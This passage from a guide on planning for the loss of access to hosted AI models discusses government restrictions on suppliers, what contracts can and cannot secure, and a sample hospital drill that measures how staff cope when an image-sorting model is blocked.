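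Each important program needs a replacement that staff have already tested. A second supplier helps if the first fails, but the same government may restrict both. HSF Kramer cites reports that US officials also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 that June. A customer outside the United States might therefore keep a less capable model on its own computers for essential tasks.

A contract can't override a government order. Legion claimed a "contractual right" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), but still lost access. A contract can still specify who receives an emergency notice, whether the customer gets a refund, and how much the supplier will help the customer move to another model.

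The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access directly with each other. Britain's AI Security Institute had further trouble in September, when Anthropic reportedly declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### What a drill should measure

Suppose the hospital's image sorter uses a hosted model. At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the hospital blocks the model on a test system that receives copies of the day's X-rays, while the real sorter keeps working. Staff then carry out the emergency plan and record the results.

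| What to measure | What a bad result might mean |
|---|---|
| Minutes until someone notices | Alerts go to people who have left for the weekend |
| Programs that fail but were not on the list | Another product depends on the same model |
| Requests that still reach the blocked model | Staff missed a route through a reseller |
| Minutes until the replacement works | Nobody on duty has the password |
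| Urgent scans that the replacement misses | The older model needs different instructions |
| Longest wait for an urgent scan | Radiologists need another way to find urgent cases |
| Minutes until normal service returns | Staff don't know which tests to repeat first |

The hospital should also practise without any AI model. If 60 scans are waiting and radiologists read 30 an hour, a patient with a brain bleed who joins the end of the queue waits two hours. A technician who flags suspicious scans might cut that to a few minutes, and the drill can show whether one person can keep up. An afternoon's drill can't show whether the staff could do this for 18 days, so the hospital should also draw up a rota for the extra shifts and check that it has enough people to fill it.
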